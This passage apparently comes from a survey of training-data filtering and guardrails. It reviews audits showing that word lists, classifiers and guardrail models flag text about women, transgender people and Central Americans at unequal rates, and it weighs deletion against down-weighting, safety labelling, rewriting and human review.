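These rates had little effect on women's overall share, which by the study's counts was 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering with the Shutterstock list and 21.2 percent afterwards. Most of the imbalance was already present in the web pages or in the databases used to identify people.

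The kind of text removed may matter more than the amount. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering, so the filters' users probably wanted some of these removals. Others look like mistakes, since one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list was "married to".

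The last two filters in the table are linear classifiers that keep documents resembling a chosen collection. Stranisci and Hardmeier call this document similarity, but it doesn't involve cosines between embeddings. The Reddit-based filter removed 45 percent of all sentences but only 31 percent of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the remaining text. An auditor who scores entries only by their closeness to respectable text could have the same problem.

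### The audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to more groups and to guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers during use. They tested two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrails on sentences from the web. None of these seven systems compares embeddings with exemplars. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning it that each system flagged.

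| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase word list | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT classifier | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 65.9 |
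| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems disproportionately remove marginalised groups from training data. Among the filters, though, almost all of the gap comes from the Shutterstock list, which is mostly sexual words. The other three flag men and women at nearly the same rate, and Hatebase flags transgender people less often than cisgender people.

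These percentages also cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they aren't removal rates. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. Together, the filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, 50 of them because of the Shutterstock list, and 20 about the second, 15 of them because of the list. The audit's method would give rates of 50 and 75 percent, which makes the second group look worse off. But the list would remove 5 percent of the sentences about the first group and 1.5 percent of those about the second.

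Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept explains how doctors examine warts. The researchers picked many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these figures may overstate how often the systems are wrong.

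The filters also missed harmful text. Among about 257,000 sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or as harmful representations of groups.

A similarity filter might treat groups even less equally than a classifier does. If the offensive examples it uses attack transgender people, ordinary writing about transgender lives may score high because it shares their subject. The filter may also misjudge reclaimed words and dialect.

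### How unequal rates change a corpus

Suppose a filter flags 2 percent of ordinary text and 10 percent of text by or about a minority group. These rates are invented. If the group accounts for 5 percent of a million entries, removing everything flagged has this effect:

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority group | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Everyone else | 950,000 | 19,000 | 931,000 |
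| Group's share | 5% | 20.8% | 4.6% |

In general, if the group's share is s, its removal rate is g and the removal rate for other text is r, then

new share = s × (1 − g) / (s × (1 − g) + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

The group loses about 8 percent of its share. Corpora often pass through several filters. If a second filter had the same rates and its flags were unrelated to those of the first, the share would fall to about 4.3 percent.

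Whether the group is worse off depends on what the 5,000 removed entries said. If 4,000 were attacks on its members, removing them may have done more good than harm. If only 500 were attacks, the filter deleted 4,500 harmless entries, perhaps including most of what the group's members had written about discrimination. An auditor needs to know each group's false-positive rate as well as its removal rate.

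### The case for filtering

Developers who release a model's weights can't rely on steering to correct it later, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch steering off. Filtering the training data is the best-supported way to keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of these models, and it becomes more effective as models get larger. For Rathi and Radford's largest model, filtering out medical tokens had the same effect on medical text as training it with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

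The results against toxicity filtering come from fairly small models and extreme choices, such as adding an entire forum or keeping only the safest text, so they don't show that removing the worst 1 percent of a web corpus does harm. In fine-tuning, SafeTulu made models safer by removing a fifth of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI improved models more than removing discussion of misbehaving AI did, but still suggests filtering out especially harmful examples of AI behaviour.

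### Alternatives to deletion

**Down-weighting** keeps a flagged entry but reduces how much the model learns from it. The developer multiplies each entry's loss by a weight, which is 1 for ordinary entries and lower for flagged ones. With a weight of 0.5 in the invented corpus, the minority group's effective share would be 4.8 percent instead of 4.6. Rathi and Radford also tried a token-level version, in which the model reads the flagged tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. This might let a model learn from a news report without learning to repeat the insult it quotes.

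**Labelling** leaves the text in place and marks it as unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning token into unsafe passages, then steered the model away from text likely to lead to that token as it wrote. Together with their rewritten data, this cut the attack success rate to about 8 percent. The rate was about 30 percent when they added the warnings only during later fine-tuning.

Li, Tang and colleagues used a small classifier to add a label, "safe" or "unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words. When their model was then fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded only 7 percent of the time if the developer controlled how customers trained and ran it, but 79.5 percent of the time without that control.

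Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, labelled and rewrote text from a collection of historical books and newspapers. An existing toxicity classifier had given high scores to text in capital letters and to words such as "army". They trained their own classifier to rate five kinds of harm, then had a language model add content warnings to mildly toxic texts and rewrite the worst ones. But rewriting can lose information. Maini and colleagues' system turned the caption of a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and child. The opening of the conversation mentions neither the place nor the year.

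**Human review** is practical if people read only part of what the filter flags. In the invented corpus, reading all 24,000 flagged entries at 30 seconds each would take 200 hours, but a corpus a thousand times larger would take 200,000. An auditor could have people read the entries just above the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common, and a random sample of the higher-scoring ones. Two people should read each entry, since the two students in the audit disagreed on about 15 percent of their decisions.

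**Reporting removal rates by group** would let others see a filter's side effects. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish each word list with figures on how often it flags text about different groups. For a similarity filter, a useful report would give the number of entries about each group before filtering, the share of all those entries removed at several thresholds, and the share of removed entries found harmless in a hand-checked sample. Names and group terms can identify text about a group but not text by its members. To identify text by members, an auditor would need other evidence, such as how authors describe themselves on their own websites.
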